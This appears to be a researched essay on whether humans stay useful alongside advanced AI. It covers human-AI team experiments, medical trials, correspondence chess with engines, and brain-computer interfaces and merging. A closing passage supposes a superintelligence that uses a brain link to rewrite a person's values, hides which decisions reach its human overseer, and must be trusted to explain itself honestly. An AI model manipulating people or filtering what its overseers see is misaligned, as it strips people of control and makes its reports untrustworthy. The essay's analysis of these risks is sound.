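Two studies from 2026 tested teams of people and recent language models on a wide range of questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people recruited online. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) used 3,957 items and 416 people, with models from Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini families. Both studies used a vote among several people as the human answer to each question. The table shows the results for Sonnet from Shi and colleagues.

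| Share of questions | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People right | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| People right, AI wrong | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| AI right, people wrong | about 28% | 15.5% |
| Perfect chooser right | about 78% | 78.0% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others in their column.)

In both studies, a perfect chooser would have beaten the AI by a wide margin, but some of that margin is luck. Like the coin, people who guess will sometimes be right when the AI is wrong, especially on questions with few possible answers. The usable gain is therefore smaller than 9 or 13 points, but neither study shows how much smaller.

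Xu and colleagues tried to capture it with automatic rules based on how confident the AI and the people were. The two best rules switched to the human answer only when the AI's confidence was low and the people's was high enough. They scored 69.3%, 0.4 points above the AI alone, a difference too small to distinguish from zero given the number of questions. Switching would do harm on about three questions for every one where it would help, and the AI's confidence gave little indication of which was which. On questions about spotting deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at telling them apart.

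The researchers also tried showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the AI was unsure. This raised people's score from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. But most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, people improved by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. They tended to focus on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

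The participants were members of the public, and some of the questions were about graduate-level science. Experts would probably have corrected more mistakes. Shi's study also recruited people online, but it chose tasks on which both the people and the AI made mistakes, so they were almost equally accurate. Those conditions should have favoured teamwork.

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet proposed up to three answers with reasons, in random order and without marking one as best. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. People scored 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions, and 64.5% with Gemini's method. Gemini alone scored about 63.4%, calculated from the reported figures. The result with Gemini's method meets the definition of complementarity, but the gain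 of about one point over Gemini alone could be chance, and Sonnet alone still did better.

Seeing the AI's suggestions changed which questions people got right. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, but after seeing Sonnet's suggestions they were right only 20.6% of the time. With Gemini's method, their accuracy fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%. People did better on questions that the AI got right, so their overall scores barely changed, but their answers had become more like the AI's and so less useful for correcting it. People with Sonnet's suggestions corrected it on about 7% of all questions and were wrong where it was right on about 11%, so the team scored nearly four percentage points below Sonnet alone.

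These comparisons may slightly exaggerate the harm. People weren't assigned to the different kinds of help in a way that would prove cause and effect, and on some factual questions the AI working alone could search the web but the AI helping people couldn't.

Shi and colleagues also collected the answers first and let a program choose between them. They tested 260 combinations of tasks, models and measures of confidence. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better single source. Some combinations gained, but no method gained consistently.

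People did have one advantage over a second AI, which was that their errors were less like the models' errors. The correlation was 0.41 between people and the models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have scored 78% to 79% with a person and a model, and 74.9% with the two models. So in 2026 people could still contribute something that another leading model couldn't. But this comparison includes only one other model, and a developer could train an AI to make different mistakes.

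### Doctors

In medicine, people have failed to benefit from an AI that was better than they were. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it had 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had it could have gained 16 points by copying its answers.

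The trial used written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and decided what to record, so it left out much of what a doctor knows and an AI doesn't. In a later trial, which the same group published in 2025, doctors chose tests and treatments instead of making a diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the result was better for teams than in the first trial but still did not show complementarity.

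Doctors can go wrong by trusting AI too much as well as too little. Margondai and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when a supposed AI gave the right suggestion, and between 20% and 45% of the time when it gave a wrong one. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another study, radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own reading of the image. On average, the AI didn't improve their performance.

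Working with AI may also make the human partner less skilled. After endoscopists began using AI to find growths in the colon, the share of patients in whom they found one when working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, which could mean they had lost some skill. But the study covered only 19 endoscopists, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of performance did not fall significantly. If the loss is real, it would gradually remove the human corrections that a team depends on.

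### Why teams win for a while

A mathematical model by Amin and colleagues explains why a team may do better than both partners at one level of AI ability and worse at another. In the model, a person and an AI both estimate an unknown quantity, such as how ill a patient is. Each works from a set of clues, and more clues make the estimate more precise (precision is one divided by the variance of the error). The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has (0.6 means six in ten).

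The person in the model makes the same mistake as the radiologists. They treat the AI's opinion as completely independent, so if both have seen the same blood test, they count it twice. Economists call this correlation neglect. Let *τ*₀ be the precision of what was known beforehand, *τ*H that of the person's clues and *τ*A that of the AI's. The average squared errors are

- human alone: 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*H)
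- AI alone: 1/(*τ*₀ + *τ*A)
- team: 1/*T* + 2*λτ*A/*T*², where *T* = *τ*₀ + *τ*H + *τ*A.

The second part of the team's error comes from the overlap. With *τ*₀ and *τ*H both set to 1 and *λ* to 0.6, the errors are as follows (lower is better).

| AI's precision | Human alone | AI alone | Team that double-counts | Team that combines perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
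| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.453 | 0.428 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

In the top row, the AI is too weak to make up for the double-counting, so the person would do better to ignore it. In the two middle rows, the team does better than either partner alone. In the bottom row, the AI is good enough that the person's mistakes in combining the evidence outweigh the benefit of their own clues.

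The team starts to beat the human once the AI's precision passes

(*τ*₀ + *τ*H)(2*λ* − 1),

which is 0.4 in this example. If less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the person's, this threshold disappears and even a weak AI helps. The AI alone starts to beat the team once its precision passes

[*τ*H − 2*λτ*₀ + √((*τ*H − 2*λτ*₀)² + 8*λτ*H(*τ*₀ + *τ*H))] / 4*λ*,

which is about 1.21 here. Teams therefore win when the AI has between 40% and 121% of the human's precision. More overlap narrows this range from both ends, and once *λ* reaches 0.75 in the example, there is no level of AI ability at which the team is best.

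If people keep using AI the same way as it improves, they eventually pass the upper limit. Amin and colleagues think training and better design could raise that limit, for instance by having the AI show people only what they don't already know. They also prove that a person who combined the evidence perfectly would always add value, as the last column shows. That seems to contradict Yampolskiy, because it would mean a human never has to become useless, however good the AI gets.

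But the proof applies only while the person knows something the AI doesn't. In the example, a perfect team beats the better partner by 0.056 when the AI is as precise as the person, and by only 0.003 when the AI's precision is 1.5. The gain reaches zero at a precision of about 1.67, because the AI then has every clue the person has. Nobody has measured *λ* for real jobs, so the model can't predict when this would happen in medicine or any other field.

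In nearly all of these experiments a human made the final decision, but a superintelligence would presumably be better at that too, and could ask people for what they know and weigh it properly. For example, a patient can tell it where the pain is without choosing the treatment. People could improve its decisions for as long as they knew things that it couldn't find out more easily by itself, but they would only supply information and have no say in what it decided.

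## The record of chess: human-computer teams from 1998 to now

Most people in those experiments had little practice with their AI. Chess players, by contrast, have teamed up with computers for almost thirty years, competing for titles and money. In that time, computers have gone from playing at roughly the world champion's level to playing far above it.

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he tried what he called advanced chess, in which each player had a computer running an engine, a program that searches through possible moves and picks the best. He had beaten his opponent, Veselin Topalov, 4–0 a month earlier without computers. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov said the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

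In 2005 the website Playchess held a freestyle tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with powerful machines. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs, won with three ordinary computers and a good method for deciding what the engines should examine. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, strong players with a machine and a worse process.

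This was a single tournament, and nobody tested the winners' method against another method using the same players and machines. But teams did beat engines playing alone. The engines of 2005 were about as strong as the best humans, and theory predicts that teams do well when the two are closely matched.

### What a correspondence champion could add

The best record since then comes from correspondence chess, in which opponents send each other moves over months or years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and players get 50 days for every ten moves, so the human has ample time to contribute.

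Jon Edwards, an American, won the federation's 32nd World Championship in October 2022. *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) describes his 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. Before the game, Edwards had prepared a bishop move that seems to lose a knight. Engines rejected it for days, but four moves later White can sacrifice a bishop next to the enemy king and win by force. When Edwards gave an engine that later position, its evaluation changed to a win for White. He knew to look for this type of sacrifice because he had written a book about it.

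Engines miss such moves because they can't examine every line of play. If each side has about 30 legal moves at every turn, there are about 5 × 10¹⁷ ways to play the next six moves on both sides. Edwards's two servers, which evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, would need about 170 years to check them all. An engine therefore has to abandon most lines early, and a line that has just lost a knight is an obvious one to abandon.

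Edwards also chose openings based on what engines did well and badly. With Black he looked for long sequences of forced exchanges, which an engine could follow to a draw. With White he wanted locked positions, where the engine rated a dozen moves as equally good and the human player had to supply a plan. But human insight may not fully explain his results, since he says he beat Lobanov partly because Russian players lacked powerful computers.

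Older engines evaluated the positions at the end of their search using rules that programmers wrote. Newer ones use neural networks trained on huge numbers of positions, and can often identify a good position without calculating what follows. Stockfish, the leading engine, first used a neural network in August 2020.

In his magazine article, Edwards still insisted that humans had a role, but he is much gloomier in a later paper, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). When he checked his own favourite old games with the new engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. He now thinks the main hope for humans is slow manoeuvring in locked positions, as in his game against Sergey Osipov in the world final. Edwards took 37 moves to make Osipov push one pawn to the square he wanted. Forcing it one square further would have taken more than 50, and a game counts as drawn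 if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move. He tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

I trust the paper more than the article, because a champion has a strong motive to say that champions still matter, and even his best example of a human plan against the new engines did not win.

### How the recent finals were decided

World championship finals have become steadily harder to win by playing better. Hans Berliner won the championship that began in 1965 with 12 more wins than losses. The federation's tables show six wins for the winner of ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, which started in 2009, and three for the winner of its *World Championship 29 Final*, which started in 2015. The table gives the later results that have full counts. Its last column excludes Steffen Bock's games in the 32nd final and Aleksandr Dronov's in the 33rd.

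| Final | Started | Games finished | Games with a winner | Without Bock or Dronov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd | 2020 | 136 | 17 | 4 of 120 |
| 33rd | 2022 | 136 | 10 | 0 of 120 |
| 34th | 2024 | about 57 of 105 | 0 | 0 |

Edwards won the 32nd final with 14 draws and two wins, against Miroslav Michalek and Steffen Bock. His paper attributes one of these wins to a clerical error without specifying which. Bock lost 13 of his 16 games, while nobody else lost more than two. A Chess.com post, *32nd iccf wc statistics*, lists every loss in the tournament as a resignation. But a poster in a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, ran a couple of Bock's losses through Stockfish and found that the final positions were even.

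So Bock probably gave up for reasons unrelated to the positions on the board. In that case, the clerical error was probably Michalek's, which would mean Edwards became world champion without outplaying anyone. If the error was Bock's, the game against Michalek is the only one Edwards could have won by better play.

Four players tied on nine points. The tie-break rewards a player for beating opponents who score well. All four had beaten Bock, but Edwards won the title because he had also beaten Michalek, who finished half a point above the other players his three rivals had beaten. Edwards says he was very lucky.

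The 33rd ICCF World Championship final had 126 draws and ten wins, though forum posts describe it as 126 draws and no decisive games. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, explains that all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of Dronov, a former world champion. He died on 7 December 2023, according to another member's post in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum thread that Uski (2023) started during the event. The ten players who received a win against him drew all their other games and now share the title. The six who had drawn with him finished half a point behind.

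The 34th final began with only 15 players because the federation couldn't find 17 qualified players who wanted to play. By late August 2026, 54% of the games had finished, all of them draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The federation has postponed the next final to 2027.

Kasparov's lesson about process may help to explain this. In 2005 a good method was rare enough that a team with one could beat grandmasters. Edwards says that nearly all the finalists now have powerful computers and know how to use them well, so a good method no longer gives much of an advantage.

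### What the draws might be hiding

In *ELO rating*, a long argument on the chess site Lichess, some posters take the draws as proof that humans no longer matter. One of them counted 136 draws and a single win in the 2024 Candidates' tournament, and says the loser made a huge blunder that was not among the engine's top five moves. Another poster cited a recent qualifying game to argue that a human with an engine can still go wrong, so engines can still improve. Someone replied that even a weak engine immediately rejects the losing move, so the human must have overruled it. On this view, people can now affect the result only by interfering. This fits the experiments on human-AI teams, in which a few wrong overrides could cancel the person's whole contribution.

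But a draw doesn't show that two players are equally good, and engine testers have run into the same problem. An earlier page of *ELO rating* explains that Stockfish's developers stopped using balanced openings for their regular tests in June 2023 because those games produced so few winners. They now start from positions in which one side already has an advantage, so that a win is about as likely as a draw, and newer versions still beat older ones from these positions.

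One poster estimates that, at three minutes a move from a balanced start, Stockfish never beats an opponent unless that opponent is rated more than 200 points below the best engines on Elo, the standard chess rating system. A 200-point gap normally means that the stronger player scores about 76%. So a human could in principle improve an engine's play quite a lot without winning any extra games.

Changes to the rules might reveal such differences. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a discussion Uski started, another member describes a new high-level tournament that imposes openings of the kind used in engine championships. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, reports plans to test a different scoring system in a strong correspondence tournament. If some players then consistently beat opponents who use the same engines, they must be contributing something.

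In *ELO rating*, a defender of the human role points to the lower rounds, where players with the same engines still beat one another. But his example was a tournament played between 2017 and 2020, mostly before Stockfish had a neural network. According to an ICCF table for a preliminary section that had finished by March 2025, six players rated from 1938 to 2410 drew all 15 games among themselves. All six beat the seventh player, who was rated 1525. A player rated 2410 would normally score about 94% against one rated 1938. This is only one section, but it suggests that a modest player who carefully follows a modern engine can draw with a much stronger player.

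None of these tournaments compares a human-engine team with the same engine playing alone. Edwards dismisses the idea that someone could draw with correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop, and challenges anyone who believes it to prove it. A Lichess poster expects that running Stockfish for three minutes a move would produce only draws, but doesn't know anyone who could be bothered to try. The poster is probably right about current finals, because engines rarely lose from a balanced start. If so, the human no longer affects the result, but may still add something to the play.

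People keep playing. The preliminaries attracted 221 entrants in 2026, up from 180 the year before. But Edwards says there is no meaningful money in it. People enjoy it enough to play for nothing, which doesn't show that anyone would pay for their help.

### Where chess differs from other work

Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, a player who makes no losing mistakes can't be beaten, however good the opponent. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) points out that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, because modern players make far fewer mistakes. Most work has no such limit on the value of extra skill. A slightly better drug or engine design can be worth billions, so a human contribution too small to win a chess game might still be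 valuable elsewhere.

Chess also has fixed rules and a clear score. An engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result, but nobody can run a foreign policy a million times to find the best version, and people would disagree about what counted as a win. The engine also has complete information about the position, so a human partner has no private information to add, unlike a doctor who notices how a patient walks. So people probably stopped being useful in chess earlier than they will in work where the goals are unclear and only people know some of the facts.

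Correspondence chess, however, gives players an unusually long time to think, an average of five days per move, so human slowness is not a disadvantage. A team that matches an engine over two years of correspondence play could still be useless where speed matters. In high-speed trading, for example, programs react in milliseconds, and even the quarter of a second a person needs to approve a trade would be far too long.

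About 25 years passed between Deep Blue's victory and a world final in which nobody won a game on the board. The same change could take longer in open-ended work, which is harder to learn, or happen sooner, because AI now improves faster than chess engines did for most of that period. But a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at open-ended work too, so the differences between chess and other work mainly affect how long human-AI teams stay useful, and have much less effect on whether they would still be useful once superintelligence exists.

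## Measurements of the brain and its interfaces: could people merge with AI?

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, but they still use their engines through a screen and a keyboard. Supporters of merging with AI want a closer connection. Some would link the brain directly to a computer, and others would move part or all of the mind into one.

### What a brain link is meant to achieve

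The best-known case for merging is *The Merge*, a 2017 essay by Altman, the head of OpenAI. He argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, so it would be better to have one team whose members all care about one another. Otherwise, he guesses, people will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system, and then fade away. He uses "merge" very loosely, to mean anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought that phones and social media had already begun the process.

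Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company as a research lab with a long-term mission, which suggests that a product is some way off. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that its first funding round raised $250 million or slightly more. According to Gülen's *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* (2026), the company plans to use ultrasound to connect neurons to AI without invasive surgery. OpenAI gives fairly ordinary reasons for investing, such as a more natural way to use AI, and doesn't repeat Altman's warning that people may fade away if they don't merge with AI.

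Elon Musk's case for Neuralink, which he founded in 2016, is about bandwidth, the rate at which a channel carries information. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), quotes him as saying that "we have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that a faster link would let people live in symbiosis with AI.

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, made a broader case in early 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*. He imagines everyone commanding AIs equivalent to a thousand-person company, and thinks people could probably keep up only by augmenting their brains. He thinks wearable devices, such as earphones that pick up the brain's electrical activity, might be enough, or perhaps even a better user interface. He expects governments will have to protect people who opt out of merging, because those who merge would probably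 outcompete them.

Some supporters hoped that cyborgs would reach superintelligence first. In *The Case for Cyborgs*, Albrecht (2024) expected language models to stop improving soon and proposed augmented humans as the better route. The models kept improving, so a brain link would now have to catch up with them.

### Replacing, copying or improving the brain

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its 2024 sequel, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect the brain to outside computers in the 2030s, and that the machine part will then grow until it does nearly all the thinking. Nothing like this exists. The closest work in people is an experimental memory device that stimulates the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, with patterns based on the patient's own brain activity. It has helped some epilepsy patients remember images,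 but it assists a working hippocampus rather than replacing any part of the brain.

Whole brain emulation would copy the brain instead. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the steps in a 2008 report, *Whole Brain Emulation*. Technicians would preserve a brain, slice it very thinly and scan the slices in enough detail to trace the connections between neurons. A computer would then reconstruct the network and run it as a program. The most likely scanning methods would destroy the original brain.

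In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or about 600,000 times as many. The MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 2025, and a human brain is more than a million times that volume. Besides the wiring, a model of a brain also needs data on how strongly each connection acts and how it changes with experience. Researchers published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986, and almost forty years later nobody had a complete working emulation of it.

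Biological enhancement is easier to start but takes much longer to produce results. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11 IQ points, if genetic predictors became far better than they were. A 2019 study by Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the predictors of that time. At least one American company, Herasight, was selling this kind of selection by 2025. But a child from an embryo chosen today won't finish university until the late 2040s, and even a gain of 11 points would leave the child well within the normal human range.

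### Ten bits per second

Musk's argument assumes that the mind produces information faster than the body can send it, but Zheng and Meister collected measurements that suggest it doesn't. They count information in bits. One bit is enough to pick between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to pick among 1,024. In an interview with The Transmitter, they explain that what a typist types in the next second could be any of about 1,000 strings of letters, which is about 10 bits.

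An advanced typist writes 120 words a minute, so

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

The figure of one bit per character is low because a reader of English can often guess the next letter. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply if they have to type random letters. Small differences in how hard they hit the keys don't count as information here, since they don't change the text.

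Slow fingers can't fully explain the result. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder memorized the one he was given in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Turning the cube to solve it took him about as long. If hand speed were the main limit, he should have spent much less time studying the cube than turning it.

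| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising an object | 30 to 50 |

Ten bits per second is therefore a round number for a range of about 5 to 50. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated a still lower figure, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the capacity to select what to attend to, in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*. Part of the spread comes from the method. Zheng and Meister get 13 bits per second for someone listening to a talk, a third of the figure for speech, largely because they deduct more for the predictability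 of language.

The senses take in far more information. Each light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so 6 million of them can transmit about 1.6 billion, over 100 million times the rate of behaviour. The ratio is lower when measured at the million fibres leaving the eye, which carry at most about 100 million bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10 million bits per second for the output of a human retina, which is still about a million times the rate of typing.

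Over 16 waking hours, 10 bits per second adds up to 576,000 bits, or 72 kilobytes. At one bit per character, that is enough to encode a novel of about 115,000 words. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second could send that much data in about six thousandths of a second. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed information at this 10-bit rate day and night for a hundred years would collect less than 4 gigabytes.

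The main scientific objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. In a comment reported by Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of our neurons. Sauerbrei had earlier called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

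In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs the implant maker Paradromics, calculates that it takes about 465 bits per second to describe a person's posture, using 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, recorded ten times a second. But the calculation treats the joints as moving independently, which overstates what a person controls. Information about posture also matters more for controlling a robot arm than for Musk's plan, since a superintelligence would hardly need people to tell it how to balance.

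People could also have a fast stream of thought that never shows in their behaviour. Zheng and Meister call this idea "the Musk illusion". They think the mind feels richer than it is because we could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, although we do only one. That explains the feeling but doesn't rule out a hidden stream. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, still treats its speed as an open question, because all the measurements involve a natural body. Jiang doubts that it could be thousands of times faster than behaviour, given that the brain evolved to control a body with slow muscles.

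The limit would matter much less if people could think many thoughts at once. But even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, and Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why. Nobody knows what an implant would have to change in the brain to remove this restriction.

### What interfaces can do now

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, a rate he could also reach by telephone. The best implants are now close to that rate. The Neuralink figures are the company's own, as reported in Tesla Mag's running dossier, *Neuralink*. The table also includes Brainfingers, a headband that picks up electrical signals from the forehead, which was tested against a computer mouse in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026).

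| Interface | Reported performance | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfingers headband | pointing at targets | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Mouse, same study | pointing at targets | 4.8 to 6.4 |
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | up to 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Neuralink, cursor | several users in this range, one above 10 | 8 to 10 |
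| Mouse, Neuralink's figure | average able-bodied user | 8 to 10 |

(The rates for speech and for imagined finger movements assume five characters a word and one bit per character, as for the typist.)

The rates for cursors and text aren't strictly comparable, because cursor rates are calculated as if every target were equally likely, while text rates allow for the predictability of English. Results also depend heavily on the test used, as the two for an ordinary mouse differ by more than half.

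Speech implants have also become more accurate. In 2024 Card and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that an implant let a man with motor neurone disease talk at about 32 words a minute, with about 97% of the words correct. This is slower than the 2023 device in the table, but its far greater accuracy makes it much more useful to him.

These results are remarkable for a paralysed person, but they give a healthy person no reason to have surgery, because the implants are only as fast as the hand and still slower than the voice. Wearable devices, which Ball hoped might be enough, are much slower still, at least judging by Brainfingers.

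The results don't yet show that the brain sets the limit, since better recording could still raise the rates. More electrodes can be worthwhile even if the message is slow, which Angle compares to a speed camera needing a detailed photograph to read a short number plate. Zheng and Meister's prediction would look doubtful if implants with many more electrodes let people write several times faster than they can speak. It would look much stronger if the rates levelled off near those of healthy hands and voices.

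Software can raise the rate by guessing what the user means, as a phone does when it completes a word, but some of the text then comes from the software. In the extreme case, a person could produce a whole report with one mental click, but the rate would then mostly measure how good the AI was at writing reports.

### Surgery, durability and time

Neuralink's implant reads the brain through fine threads that a surgical robot inserts into the cortex. Some of the threads pulled out of the brain of its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, after his operation in January 2024. Neuralink changed its methods and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 people. It also reports no serious adverse effects from the device. Jiang lists poor long-term stability among the main limitations of current brain implants, and very few people have had Neuralink's for more than two years.

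Each thread also displaces brain tissue, which makes it hard to keep adding more. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes an alternative from a patent issued in November. Neurons grown outside the body would sit on the surface of the cortex and grow into it, and a camera or electrodes would read them. The patent doesn't show that this design works in people.

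Neuralink had implanted three people by the end of 2024 and 21 by late January 2026, in trials for people with paralysis. No regulator had approved the device for general sale. Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reports that Musk promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery in 2026. In November, AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reported more than 30 participants. If that is about right, roughly ten more people received the implant in ten months, which is far from high volume. The number of people with implants would have to double 28 times from 30 to reach the world's population.

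AiSeek, which compiles news from other sources, also reports that the new trial will follow patients for 24 months. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold over that period. OpenAI expects AI to speed up research on brain interfaces, and it may well, but AI can't make two years of follow-up pass any faster. Healthy people would also need stronger evidence of safety than people who can't speak or move.

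An implant doesn't have to be replaced each time AI improves, as long as the AI runs on computers outside the skull. But both the implant and the company that supports it have to last. Zheng and Meister point out that the major makers of one kind of retinal implant went out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

### Whether a faster link would help

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that healthy people could get most of the benefits of a brain implant by using computers outside the body, with less risk and expense. The eye already takes in millions of bits per second, and a large area of cortex interprets them. In his view, the slow part is understanding the information, so a faster connection to the brain would do little unless the brain itself improved.

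Suppose an AI asks someone a question, and the person thinks for 60 seconds and speaks for ten. An implant that sent the answer instantly would cut the total from 70 seconds to 60, a 17% speedup. This is another example of the serial bottleneck, because the implant doesn't shorten the thinking, which takes most of the time.

Human thinking is slow partly because neurons are slow. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second and sends signals at up to about 120 metres per second. A computer chip runs billions of cycles a second, and its signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Each cycle accomplishes very little, so these figures don't mean that AI thinks millions of times faster. But a model writing 100 words a second would already be almost 40 times faster than a lecturer speaks, and developers can make the hardware faster, while neurons stay much the same.

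A perfect link also can't help if the brain has nothing useful to send. Experiments on human-AI teams suggest that a weaker partner helps mainly by knowing something the stronger one doesn't. Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional makes the good counterpoint that much of what people know is tacit. A mechanic may recognise a failing engine by its sound without being able to say how. Access to her brain might let an AI use that knowledge.

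This would make the link valuable until the AI had learned what the mechanic knows. The AI could probably also learn to recognise failing engines without her, by listening to many of them. Knowing what she wants and how she feels would stay useful for longer, at least to an AI that was trying to please her, and it might learn this more accurately from an implant than from conversation.

### Keeping human values in the system, and who would steer

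Some supporters would reply that merging was never meant to increase output. Altman wants a single team whose members care about one another, and on this view a slow human part is acceptable as long as it keeps human values inside the system. Merging might also preserve people's legal status, because a court that respects a person's rights would have to respect a merged person's too. Nobody could then switch off the machine half without harming someone the law protects.

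A physical connection doesn't make two parties want the same thing. An AI could read someone's wishes in perfect detail and not care about them. If it did care, people would be safe without an implant. The legal argument is a bit stronger, but owning an AI in the ordinary way would also give people a legal claim over it, and both claims depend on somebody enforcing the law against a much more capable party.

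A link that writes to the brain also adds the danger that a superintelligence might use it to change a person's values to match its own. The two would then agree, but their agreement would owe little to human values. Altman admits in his essay that he finds it very hard to resist social media algorithms, which reach him only through a screen.

Whether the person in a human-AI hybrid would still be in control depends partly on how many decisions each part makes. Suppose the person can consider and approve one decision every five seconds, or 11,520 in a 16-hour day. If the machine part makes a million decisions in the same day, the person sees about one in 87, and the machine has to choose which. People can try to avoid this by setting goals and leaving the details to the machine, as a company's owner leaves them to employees. Ten bits per second is more than enough for that, since a single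 bit can stop a project. But to decide well whether to stop it, the person has to know what the project is doing, and would depend on the machine to explain it honestly.

Faster decoding could also weaken control. Jiang points out that the brain prepares words and movements that the person then cancels, so an interface also has to identify which ones the person chooses. Waiting for confirmation limits the interface to the person's pace, but if it acts on the first sign of an intention, it may do things the person would have decided against. Angle similarly says that letting an AI control most of a prosthesis's movement reduces the user's agency.

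A merged person might not notice the loss of control. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. They showed a picture of a chicken claw to the half of one patient's brain that controls speech, and a snowy scene to the other half. His left hand, which the second half controls, picked out a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He was explaining a choice that the speaking half of his brain hadn't made, and he seems to have believed his explanation. A machine part differs from half a brain, but the case suggests that people can't reliably tell from how they feel whether they are in charge.

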